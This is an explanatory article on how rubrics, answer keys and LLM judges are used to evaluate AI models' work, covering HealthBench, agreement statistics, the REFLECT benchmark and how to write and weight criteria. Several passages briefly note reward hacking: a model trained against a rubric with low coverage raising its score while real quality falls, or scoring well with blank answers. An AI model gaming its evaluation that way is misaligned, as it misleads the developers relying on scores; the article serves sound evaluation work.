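# Rubrics and Answer Keys for Evaluating the Work of AI Models

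## What rubrics and answer keys are, and why evaluators of AI work use them

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, often with weights or descriptions of each score level. An answer key sets in advance which answers count as right. It can be a final answer, a worked solution or, for a computer program, a suite of tests. Schools and examination boards used both long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric from its origins in educational measurement to its use in evaluating and training large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

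A rater is a person who scores work. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores or compares work, though some papers call it a verifier or a grader. "Evaluator" covers both raters and LLM judges.

### One answer, graded four ways

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of an international medical benchmark to Japanese health care. In one case, a user in Japan writes to a chatbot about acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, tells the user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to consult the #7119 triage line. An evaluator has to decide how good this answer is.

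In holistic scoring, an evaluator reads a model's work and gives it a single mark, such as 7 out of 10. If the evaluator has no list of criteria, this is also rubric-free judging. Holistic scoring can still use a rubric if the rubric describes what work that earns a 7 looks like as a whole.

In analytic scoring, the evaluator judges each criterion separately and then combines the results. The chest-pain case has 25 criteria, and the one about calling the emergency number is worth nine points. It is presence-based, meaning it rewards an answer for containing something. Absence-based criteria penalise undesirable properties such as errors. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses another case from the same benchmark as an illustration. In it, an emergency physician asks about a rise in cardiac arrests, and one criterion penalises an answer for wrongly claiming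 that vasopressin should replace epinephrine. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, including negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points available. With invented criteria worth +9, +5, +4 and −8, an answer that meets the first two and avoids the penalty scores 14/18, or 0.78. If it also triggers the penalty, it scores 6/18, or 0.33.

Educators often reserve the word "rubric" for a grid that describes several levels of performance on each criterion. The medical criteria here are simpler, since each is either met or not. Chen and colleagues call rubrics with such criteria "atomic".

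A third evaluator might receive anchor papers, which are real pieces of work with agreed scores. If experts had scored three earlier answers about chest pain at 3, 6 and 9, the evaluator would decide which of them the new answer most resembles. A fourth might receive a reference solution, a worked answer that a cardiologist wrote for comparison. The evaluator can easily see what Claude left out by comparing the two answers, but has to decide without help whether anything Claude added is harmless or a mistake.

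The contents of a rubric or answer key can affect a score more than the answer itself does. Hisada and colleagues first graded an answer from Claude with a rubric that they had machine-translated from a Brazilian case but not adapted. That version required Brazilian emergency numbers and took points off answers that did not suggest taking aspirin. Claude scored 0.51. The same answer scored 0.84 with a rubric adapted by Japanese physicians, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts changed. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated emergency-call criterion and 48 met the adapted one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not give the number 119. A grader marking by overall impression might well have passed them.

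### Why evaluators need help

Researchers call the underlying difficulty scalable oversight, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as the problem of getting a reliable signal about a system's work when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system. The paper cites a 2022 finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, though these models are also better critics.

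The plainest obstacle to judging an AI model's work is lack of knowledge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 members of the public medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Four physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy, but the participants did not see those labels, which would have corrected them. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were very likely to follow the advice. When asked whether a doctor or the model had written an answer, they were right about half the time. The two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or reading ease, so verbosity does not explain the result.

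In other settings, style does sway evaluators. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of scoring and found that they treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Fluency, length and apparent completeness led them to miss errors.

Careful expert reading is also slow, and developers want hundreds of thousands of judgments. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent 129,770 requests to five LLM judges in just under 24 hours, and the evaluation calls cost about $237. No panel of specialists works that fast or that cheaply. But an LLM judge can lack the same facts as the model it grades, so automated grading still requires help.

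A rubric or answer key gives the evaluator knowledge. The best direct evidence comes from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which three LLM judges of increasing capability scored answers to 490 medical questions. Each question had one correct answer and one convincing but false answer. When the judges used a single generic rubric for every question, success depended heavily on which judge did the grading. When the rubrics listed the expected facts for each question, the gap between strong and weak judges narrowed. Most of the benefit came from those facts. When the researchers deleted the fact-checking criteria, the rate at which the correct answer scored higher on the hardest pairs (counting a tie as half) fell from 0.792 to 0.662, chiefly because ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. These conditions were favourable, because a rubric can provide only the knowledge that goes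 into it, and the program that wrote the detailed rubrics could consult the dataset's own statement of the relevant medical knowledge.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, the benchmark behind the chest-pain case, shows how much knowledge people now try to put into rubrics. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up, and the developers filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Then 262 physicians, from 60 countries and 26 specialties, wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A smaller set of 34 criteria, which several physicians validated,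 covers critical behaviour such as referring an emergency and applies across 3,671 of the conversations.

An LLM applies the criteria that physicians wrote. The standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose verdicts the developers checked against those of physicians. For each criterion, it receives the conversation, the answer and that criterion alone, and returns "met" or "not met". *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now use HealthBench as the core of the health testing in their published model reports.

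These scores shouldn't be read like exam percentages. For HealthBench Professional, a follow-up for clinicians' own questions, OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. *MDIA* (2026) lists a score of 0.437 for the physician-written answers. That could mean physicians answer these questions badly, but more plausibly, a short competent answer leaves many criteria unmet.

### Guiding an evaluator and testing one

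The evaluator reads the key in the uses described so far, but the key also has a use in which the evaluator must not see it.

English school examinations use keys both to guide examiners and to test them. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, explains that examiners train with a mark scheme, which sets out how to award marks. Most boards that mark on screen also test their examiners through "seeding". Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' responses and agree on a definitive mark for each. The software then mixes these responses into an examiner's ordinary workload. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) specifies that the examiner neither knows which responses are seeds nor sees the agreed marks. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop marking and retrain. The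 permitted difference depends on the question. In the example in Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), a one-mark item would probably allow no deviation, while an eight-mark item might allow one mark either way.

Developers of AI evaluations do much the same with LLM judges. Hisada and colleagues collected 997 physicians' verdicts on model answers, settled the disagreements, and compared nine judge configurations with the settled verdicts before choosing one. A planted error, a known flaw put into work to see whether an evaluator finds it, is a clearer test. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 control answers with 287 real ones. The controls for each of 13 questions were a copy of the reference answer, an answer with only the advice to call the emergency services, and a fluent but useless answer. Six questions also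 had an answer that deliberately broke a safety rule. All four judges scored all 45 controls within the expected range and caught all six violations.

The result was perfect, but the planted violations all broke rules from the list of twelve safety rules in the judges' instructions. The test therefore showed that the judges could apply the list, but not whether they would notice a dangerous instruction that the list didn't cover.

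The two uses conflict when applied to the same evaluator. Once evaluators have seen the agreed mark for an item, their agreement with it can't be used to assess their judgment, so designers of an evaluation have to hold back some keyed items from the start.

### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

Reliability is the extent to which different evaluators, or one evaluator on different occasions, give the same work the same mark. Validity, as defined in the professional standards for American educational testing, is the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Shepard, 2016). On this definition, a score is valid only for particular uses. A HealthBench score might be good enough for ranking chatbots but not for deciding whether to let one of them advise on doses.

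Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. Han and Kim had a model rewrite, in clearer words, the rubric clauses on which their five LLM judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose by the margin the researchers had set in advance.

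An LLM judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with two panels that had rated the same summaries. Correlation with three experts rose from 0.133 for the lowest-ranked judge to 0.550 for the highest-ranked, while correlation with five crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

Four statistics recur in this literature, and a small example shows how they can give conflicting results. In the table, three markers have graded five essays, each of which has a reference mark out of 20. The pass mark is 15.

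| | Reference | Close marker | Harsh marker | Reversed marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 12 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Essay B | 14 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Essay C | 16 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Essay D | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Essay E | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mean mark | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Agreement on exact mark | | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Agreement on pass or fail | | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail | | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
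| Mean absolute error | | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Spearman rank correlation | | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two sets of marks agree. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how close two marks must be to count as agreeing. The harsh marker never gives the exact reference mark, so agreement is 0% if marks must match exactly, but 100% if they can differ by up to two marks.

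Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that occurs by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party passes an essay, then kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Three in five essays pass under the reference and two in five under the harsh marker, so c = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and kappa = (0.80 − 0.48)/0.52 = 0.62. In Hisada and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion, but kappa was only 0.51 because they would have agreed on about half by chance.

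The correction matters most when flaws are rare. Imagine two evaluators who each flag 5 answers out of 100 as dangerous, and never the same ones. They agree on 90% of the answers. Kappa is slightly below zero, and rightly so, since on the one thing that anybody cares about they have no agreement at all. (Kappa has the opposite weakness too. When nearly every item falls into one class it can look poor even though the evaluators mostly concur, which is why Flathers and colleagues preferred a different index for their clinicians.)

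Mean absolute error is the average difference between the marks given and the reference marks, counting marks that are too high and too low alike. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the essays. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an essay's two ranks and n is the number of essays. A harsh marker who gives every essay two marks too few still scores 1.0, because the order is right. Adding two marks to every essay would fully correct the harsh marker's results.

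The reversed marker's marks could not be repaired so simply. This case comes from *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). The marker gives the same five marks as the reference but in reverse order, so the best essay receives the worst mark and the rank correlation is −1. A report that gave only the mean and the spread would make the marker look flawless, because both match the reference perfectly.

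Real judges show milder versions of these patterns. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge checked each answer for ten elements, and its totals correlated with the known totals at 0.921. It was also lenient, crediting answers with an average of 0.46 elements too many. This leniency hardly matters for ranking answers, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether an answer is missing something essential. Yeadon and colleagues add that when the human reference marks are themselves unreliable, agreement with them cannot support a strong claim, whatever statistic is used.

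All these figures compare an evaluator with a reference, and the reference may have the same gaps as the rubric or answer key. If physicians check an LLM judge one criterion at a time, they can agree with it on every verdict while both miss an error that no criterion mentions. Coverage is the share of important flaws that at least one criterion would detect. Farrow and colleagues illustrate low coverage with an answer whose rubric score was indistinguishable from that of the safe version even though it contained a hundredfold overdose. Low coverage also makes reward hacking more likely, in which a model's score rises during training while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

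A rubric or answer key can give evaluators knowledge they lack, but it can also narrow what they look for or leave them nowhere to record what they notice. The question for anyone who hands one out is whether it helps evaluators find flaws in general or only the flaws its author expected.

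## Choosing between one overall score and separate criteria

Rubric writers choose between holistic scoring, which gives one overall mark, and analytic scoring, which marks each criterion separately. This choice affects which flaws can lower a score, however the criteria are worded.

### The case for separate criteria

Suppose two evaluators read a chatbot's research summary and agree that it deserves 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. One gives accuracy 80% of the weight and scores the summary 5.0 overall. The other gives clarity 70% and scores it 7.5. A reader who saw only the overall scores couldn't tell that the evaluators agree about the summary's accuracy and clarity and disagree only about how much each matters. Separate scores would show this. Publishing fixed weights would settle the disagreement in advance and let others see the decision and object to it.

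Evaluators may not know how much weight they give each criterion. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes a British university department where markers gave each exam essay an overall mark and a level on each criterion. The researchers asked staff how much each criterion should count, then applied random forests, a machine-learning method, to 3,436 results to see which criteria best predicted the marks. The criteria that staff ranked highest differed from the best predictors, both within and between year groups.

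Separate criteria also show people what to fix. A developer learns more from hearing that a model lost every point for sourcing than from hearing that it scored 6 out of 10. Separate criteria make mistakes in the rubric easier to find, too. Hisada and colleagues could trace the jump in Claude's score on the chest-pain case to four verdicts, because each belonged to a written criterion that a Japanese physician could read and reject. If a grader had produced the original score as an overall impression, they would have had no specific criteria to correct.

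### Sadler's argument that the list is always incomplete

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) makes the best-developed case against preset criteria for work that has no single best answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Published rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such rubrics without exhausting them. Any list short enough to use therefore leaves out many possible criteria, and some works will have important features that the list doesn't cover.

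In his view, a longer list would not solve the problem, because experts recognise some qualities that have no name. People learn to see these qualities through experience and may be unable to describe them.

Sadler reports that experienced teachers run into the consequences regularly. They meet work that is brilliant as a whole but not outstanding on every criterion, and work that does well on every criterion and is still mediocre. Sometimes they can even name the missing criterion. They still may not use it, because publishing a list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. (This particular difficulty is milder with AI models. A developer can add a criterion and have an LLM judge rescore everything overnight, at the price of no longer being able to compare the new scores with the old ones.)

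Even with a complete list of criteria, the scores still have to be combined. Most rubrics add them, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. For example, a rubric might award up to 10 points each for accuracy, coverage, clarity and sourcing. A report whose central finding is invented might score 2 for accuracy and 9 on each of the others, for a total of 29. A sound but unexciting report with four 7s would total 28 and rank below it. Sadler describes two other rules from decision research. Under a conjunctive rule, work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade, so the report with the invented finding could not earn a good one. Under a disjunctive rule, a high enough score on any one criterion is sufficient. He suspects that good assessors already use a mixture of such rules without knowing it, which would help to explain why their overall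 judgments differ from the totals.

Adding up scores for separate criteria also ignores interactions, where the value of one quality depends on another. In medical advice, an exact dose is better than a vague one if the diagnosis is right but worse if it is wrong, yet it earns the same points for specificity either way. Six criteria can form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and no rubric writer is going to write a rule for each.

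Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. People try to find or create work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on all the criteria, and work that is strong on all of them but not good. If they fail at both, the criteria capture quality well enough. For AI evaluation, the search for bad work with high scores matters more, because a model trained against the rubric might learn to produce such work.

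He says his argument does not apply where the criteria cover everything that quality means, and gives the example of a technical solution judged on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. A sorting program fits that description much better than an essay on monetary policy does. The weakness of preset criteria also does not prove that overall marks are better.

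### The reply that nobody can check an unstated standard

Overall marks have also proved unreliable. Sadler concedes that research since the 1920s has found assessors swayed by the quality of the previous essay, by what they know of the student, and by race and gender. The research also found that they become more lenient or more severe as they work through the pile. He adds that separate criteria offer no obvious protection, since scoring each one still requires judgment.

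His positive claim, that a well-made overall judgment gives a truer picture because it can take more into account, has less support. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* calls the claim unsubstantiated and points out that its advocates mostly argue from the faults of analytic scoring. An overall mark can reflect a quality that nobody listed, but it doesn't show whether it did so in a given case or whether the quality deserved to count. Evaluators who are free to reward an original argument can also be swayed by the density of references, which misled the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*.

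Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics of rubrics relied on anecdote or personal experience, and that a number had a narrow idea of what rubrics are. According to a summary in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve rather than to grade them. This defence helps little with evaluating AI models, because evaluators usually want a score, a ranking or a decision about release.

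The criterion scores in a completed rubric may also not be the real reasons for the grade. Sadler describes assessors who decide on a total and then distribute points across the criteria to match it. Others score the criteria honestly, then adjust the result if they dislike it. Either way, the grade seems to follow from the criterion scores when it came first. In HealthBench's procedure, the LLM judge cannot work backwards from a grade because it is given one criterion at a time and never the total, though a good overall impression of an answer could still influence each verdict.

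### Evidence from schools and universities

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* reports that successive reviews of the research found no reason to prefer either holistic or analytic scoring for its reliability, validity or effect on learning. Analytic scoring takes markers longer, and studies have reached opposite results on whether it makes them agree more closely.

How consistent an evaluator needs to be depends on how the scores will be used. If an AI benchmark has thousands of cases, random errors in the overall scores will mostly cancel out, and a quick overall score for each answer may be enough to rank models well. Someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is safe to send to a patient can't rely on errors cancelling out. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the evaluators share, such as a preference for long answers.

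For *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) gathered undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors independently scored each essay, using holistic grade descriptions for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. Every assessor gave both an overall score and an analytic score. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, regardless of which descriptions the assessors used or how experienced they were. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than inexperienced ones did.

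This result is weaker evidence for "the rubric doesn't matter" than the title suggests. The same person gave both scores to each essay, and assessors who reconcile their two judgments as Sadler describes would produce this lack of difference. Agreement with the final grade is also a doubtful measure if experienced assessors have more influence on that grade. The finding about experience is still plausible, and it fits with research on theses. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study with ten examiners, starts from the widely accepted finding that shared criteria do not produce consistent marks for final undergraduate theses, because examiners interpret the criteria differently and have their own views of what makes a thesis good.

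### Checklists and expert ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared both kinds of scoring on skilled performance, which is closer to what advanced AI models now produce. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates go through a series of timed stations. At each one, they interview an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure while an examiner scores them. The examiner may use a checklist of actions, each marked done or not done, or a global rating scale, which records broader judgments of how well the candidate performed.

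Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in a study of 53 surgical residents, who had between one and six years of specialist training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two qualified surgeons marked them at each one. One surgeon completed a checklist written for that operation and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

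The researchers used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently residents performed from one station to the next. This statistic approaches 1 when every station ranks people in the same order. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the global ratings alone and 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. They concluded that completing a checklist first had not made the global ratings more reliable or valid.

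Checks against training and finished operations showed that the surgeons' ratings tracked something outside the marking itself. That is better evidence than most of the classroom research provides, since it largely measures whether markers agree with one another.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found that experienced family physicians scored higher than residents and students on global ratings of their interviews with patients, but lower than both groups on the checklists. This is probably because novices collect a lot of information in no particular order, while experts follow up informative clues and skip steps that have become irrelevant, which lowers their score on a checklist that counts steps. Hodges and colleagues then studied videotaped interviews by 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians, because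 they thought better measures would require knowing how the experts' style differed.

Checklists do not always fail in this way. In later examinations of internal medicine residents, only one of the 27 stations had ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. So the problem seems to be which actions a checklist counts, and a checklist of actions that distinguish good doctors from poor ones may work as well as a rating.

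A rubric with many small criteria that each check whether an answer mentions something can give a model more points for mentioning everything, as a diligent novice would, than for going straight to the right diagnosis in a brief answer. This may have happened to the physicians' own answers in HealthBench Professional, which scored low.

The clinical studies support overall ratings by people who can do the work themselves, not by evaluators in general. The examiners in the surgical study were surgeons. The overall ratings given by members of the public were of very little use, because they scored inaccurate medical advice about as highly as doctors' advice. For each kind of work, evaluators need to establish whether an LLM judge's overall ratings can be trusted by comparing them with experts' ratings or with outcomes.

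### Splitting the criteria and splitting the work

When a task is too large to judge at once, an evaluator can divide it in two ways. One is to divide the criteria, judging the whole work separately on, for example, accuracy, clarity and whether it answers the question. The other is to divide the work and judge one part at a time, perhaps with a single overall score for each part. An evaluator can also do both. The literature uses the word "analytic" for both practices, which has caused some confusion.

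In *Analytic or Holistic*, a much-cited Swedish experiment, Jönsson and Balan (2018) had 24 teachers grade the same four 12-year-olds, each of whom had completed four writing assignments in English. The 13 teachers in the "analytic" group received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each, and then gave each child an overall grade. The 11 in the "holistic" group received everything at once and gave only the overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the analytic group chose exactly the same grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% in the holistic group. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 for the analytic group and 0.41 for the holistic group.

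None of these teachers had to score grammar, content and style separately, so the experiment is evidence for splitting the work but did not directly test splitting the criteria.

The evidence is also modest. The teachers graded only four children, and the analytic group worked with the children's writing over months, while the holistic group read all 16 texts in a single session. When Jönsson and Balan counted grades one step apart as agreeing, the gap shrank to 94% against 90%. Both groups ranked the children in nearly the same order and gave much the same reasons. The teachers mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but differed over where one grade ended and the next began. Splitting the work seems to have helped them place those boundaries, which is useful for awarding grades but doesn't show that they noticed more flaws.

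### The REFLECT benchmark

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of splitting by measuring whether LLM judges noticed flaws in the work of deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. The tests used both the reports and the agents' step-by-step records of what they had thought, searched for and found.

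The REFLECT benchmark pairs real reports and records with copies that are identical except for one error planted by an LLM editor. The editor might swap two citation numbers, or change the fertiliser selenate to selenite, a different compound. In one report on vehicle routing, it reversed the advice on which traffic model suits which conditions. Two people with graduate-level expertise in language technology checked every pair. The benchmark contains 200 pairs of reports, 140 pairs of records where the error is in the reasoning, and 132 where it is in the use of tools such as search.

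The figures below are the percentages of planted errors that each judge detected. The judge scores the original and the altered version separately, and detects the error only if it gives the original a higher score. Ties count as failures, so a judge that gives everything 8 out of 10 detects 0%, and a result under 50% does not mean that the judge did worse than a coin toss at telling good from bad. "Rubric" means that the judge scored several dimensions and the researchers averaged the scores.

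| Judge | Material | Whole work, one score | Whole work, rubric | By piece, one score | By piece, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reports | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reports | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Reports | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reports | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Records | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Records | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
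| GPT-5.4 | Records | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Records | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |

Splitting the work helped every judge on both kinds of material, with or without a rubric. Gains ranged from 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points. A swapped citation is much easier to spot in a short passage than in a long report.

Splitting the criteria helped every judge on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging piece by piece, rose from 23.2% to 56.9%. On records, only GPT-5.4 gained, and only when it read the whole record. When they judged records piece by piece, all four judges did worse with the rubric, some only slightly, and Qwen3-32B fell from 34.3% to 21.4%.

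Wang and colleagues suggest that a rubric adds to the work of a judge that already has a long record to follow, and that a weak judge's extra scores add noise. In an invented example of such noise, a judge gives a sound step 4 each for relevance, quality and contribution. It detects that the altered step is worse and gives it 3 for quality, but its score for contribution happens to drift up to 5. Both steps average 4, so the result no longer shows the error that the judge detected. The two stronger judges lost less than one point each, which fits this explanation.

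The prompts for judging records without a rubric also named the qualities to consider, such as whether a step follows logically from the earlier ones. The judges had similar guidance in both conditions, so the comparison for records is largely between giving one score and giving several. It provides little evidence about the benefit of giving a judge new knowledge, which the question-specific rubrics in *When Rubrics Fail* did.

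The large gains on reports should be read more cautiously. An average of several scores can take more values than a single score, so it produces fewer ties, and that alone may explain some of the improvement. More importantly, the rubric's criteria for reports (relevance, factuality, expression and synthesis) were almost the same as the categories of planted errors (relevance, faithfulness, expression and synthesis). The experiment shows that, for at least one judge, a rubric can more than double the detection of the kinds of flaws its author had in mind, but not how the same rubric affects the detection of other kinds.

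Splitting the work can also make some flaws harder to notice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at catching missing evidence and poor writing when they judged piece by piece, but better at noticing shallow reflection and drift from the topic when they saw the whole. In one pair, the question was about the institutions behind digital education in Ethiopian universities, but the altered passage discussed the design of learning software and the mental load on students. The passage reads well, and its only flaw is that it doesn't address the question.

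### Conditions that favour each method

Separate criteria suit work whose important qualities people can name in advance, such as a program that must be correct, fast and robust. They also suit evaluators who lack knowledge that the criteria can supply, and decisions that somebody may need to explain or challenge. Judging by the REFLECT figures, they suit finished reports better than long records of an agent's steps, especially if the judge is weak. Adding up the scores is risky, however, because points for good prose can outweigh a serious error unless that error carries a weight that looks unreasonably large. If an invented source or a dangerous dose should fail an answer, the rubric should make avoiding it a condition of passing.

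An overall score is better when the evaluators are experts, when good work can take many forms, or when skill shows in what the work leaves out. It is also cheaper, and it may be all a developer needs to rank models over thousands of cases, provided the evaluators do not share a bias. It is a poor choice when evaluators can only judge how convincing the work sounds.

Long work is worth splitting into pieces under either method, if the budget allows. In REFLECT, a judge scoring one step of a record also received all the earlier steps. If the steps are equally long, scoring every step of a 40-step record this way means reading 820 steps of text, compared with 40 for a single pass. If that exceeds the budget, a developer could score only the steps where an error would do the most damage. At least one evaluator should still read the whole work, because drift from the question may not show in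 any single piece.

An evaluator can also give both kinds of score, as on the surgeons' forms, and can give the overall score first so that the list of criteria does not influence it. Sadler warns against adding "overall quality" to the total as another criterion, because that counts the other criteria twice. If the overall score is kept separate, a large difference between it and the sum of the criteria is a reason to reread the work. The evaluator may have been swayed by the style, or the rubric may have no criterion that covers what is wrong.

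## Writing criteria and checking that they work

Rubric writers have to turn a sense that one answer is better than another into criteria that someone else can apply. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of model answers and wrote a rubric for each pair. In one pair, a user types "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. People preferred the answer that asked, and the rubric writers had to put the reason into the rubric.

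### From examples to criteria

The writer starts by collecting strong and weak answers to the same task, or to several tasks of the same kind. Some of the weak answers should look impressive, because evaluators rarely need help recognizing a sloppy one. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse answer was at least 50% longer than the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. They also kept pairs with complicated instructions or in which a correct conclusion might hide faulty reasoning.

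Next, the writer compares the answers and describes how they differ. For the savings question, a first attempt might be "the worse answer assumed 3%", but that would miss an answer that assumed 5%. "The answer should be honest" covers both, but leaves evaluators to decide what counts as honest. The annotators' three criteria are more specific than the second attempt and more general than the first. The answer should say that key figures such as the interest rate are missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the missing information.

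Some requirements never appear in the request. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user doesn't mention them. Someone who writes criteria only by breaking the request into its parts will miss these requirements.

Each criterion should test one thing. Take the criterion "says that the rate is missing and asks for it". If an answer does only one of these, the evaluator has to choose between full credit and none, and two evaluators may choose differently. Splitting the criterion in two lets them give a clear verdict on each part. The RubricBench rubrics have between two and ten yes-or-no criteria each, mostly four to six.

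Splitting criteria can go too far, though. An answer that asks for the interest rate will almost always meet all three savings criteria, so that rubric nearly counts one strength three times. A reviewer should merge criteria that always receive the same verdict, or divide one weight among them.

Evaluators also need to be able to judge each criterion from the material they are given. When Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) reused existing rubrics for research reports and coding agents in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, they removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information, for instance, is ambiguous unless the rubric fixes a date.

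Once criteria are in writing, people can argue with them. A saver might find totals at 3% and 5%, labelled as examples, more useful than only a question in reply, but the ban on calculations based on guesses arguably rules them out. A writer who accepts this objection could narrow the criterion to figures that the answer presents as the user's actual savings.

### Setting weights and adding up the score

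Criteria rarely matter equally, so the writer gives each one a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. *From Relevance to Utility* (Shi, 2026) uses criteria with positive and negative weights to train a search engine to choose sets of documents that help a language model answer a query.

One way to combine the verdicts is to give credit both for desired items that the answer meets and for undesired items that it avoids:

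score = (weights of desired items met + absolute weights of undesired items avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose a rubric has three desired items worth 5, 3 and 2, and one undesired item, a fault, worth −4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. An answer that meets the first two items and avoids the fault scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or 12/14. If it commits the fault, it loses the 4 and scores 8/14. If it instead commits a fault that the rubric doesn't list, it still scores 12/14, however serious that fault is.

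The HealthBench formula instead subtracts penalties and divides by the positive points alone. The table compares the two.

| Answer | Credit for avoiding faults | HealthBench formula |
|---|---|---|
| Meets 5 and 3, avoids the listed fault | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Meets 5 and 3, commits the listed fault | 8/14 = 0.57 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Meets 5 and 3, commits an unlisted fault | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
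| Meets all three, commits the listed fault | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Meets only 5, avoids the listed fault | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Blank | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0/10 = 0.00 |

The two formulas always rank answers to a single rubric in the same order. They differ when scores are averaged over many tasks, because a blank answer earns points for every fault it doesn't commit. If a rubric consists mostly of penalties, a model that returns blank answers could score very well. Scoring a blank answer takes a minute and shows how many points a model can get without attempting the task.

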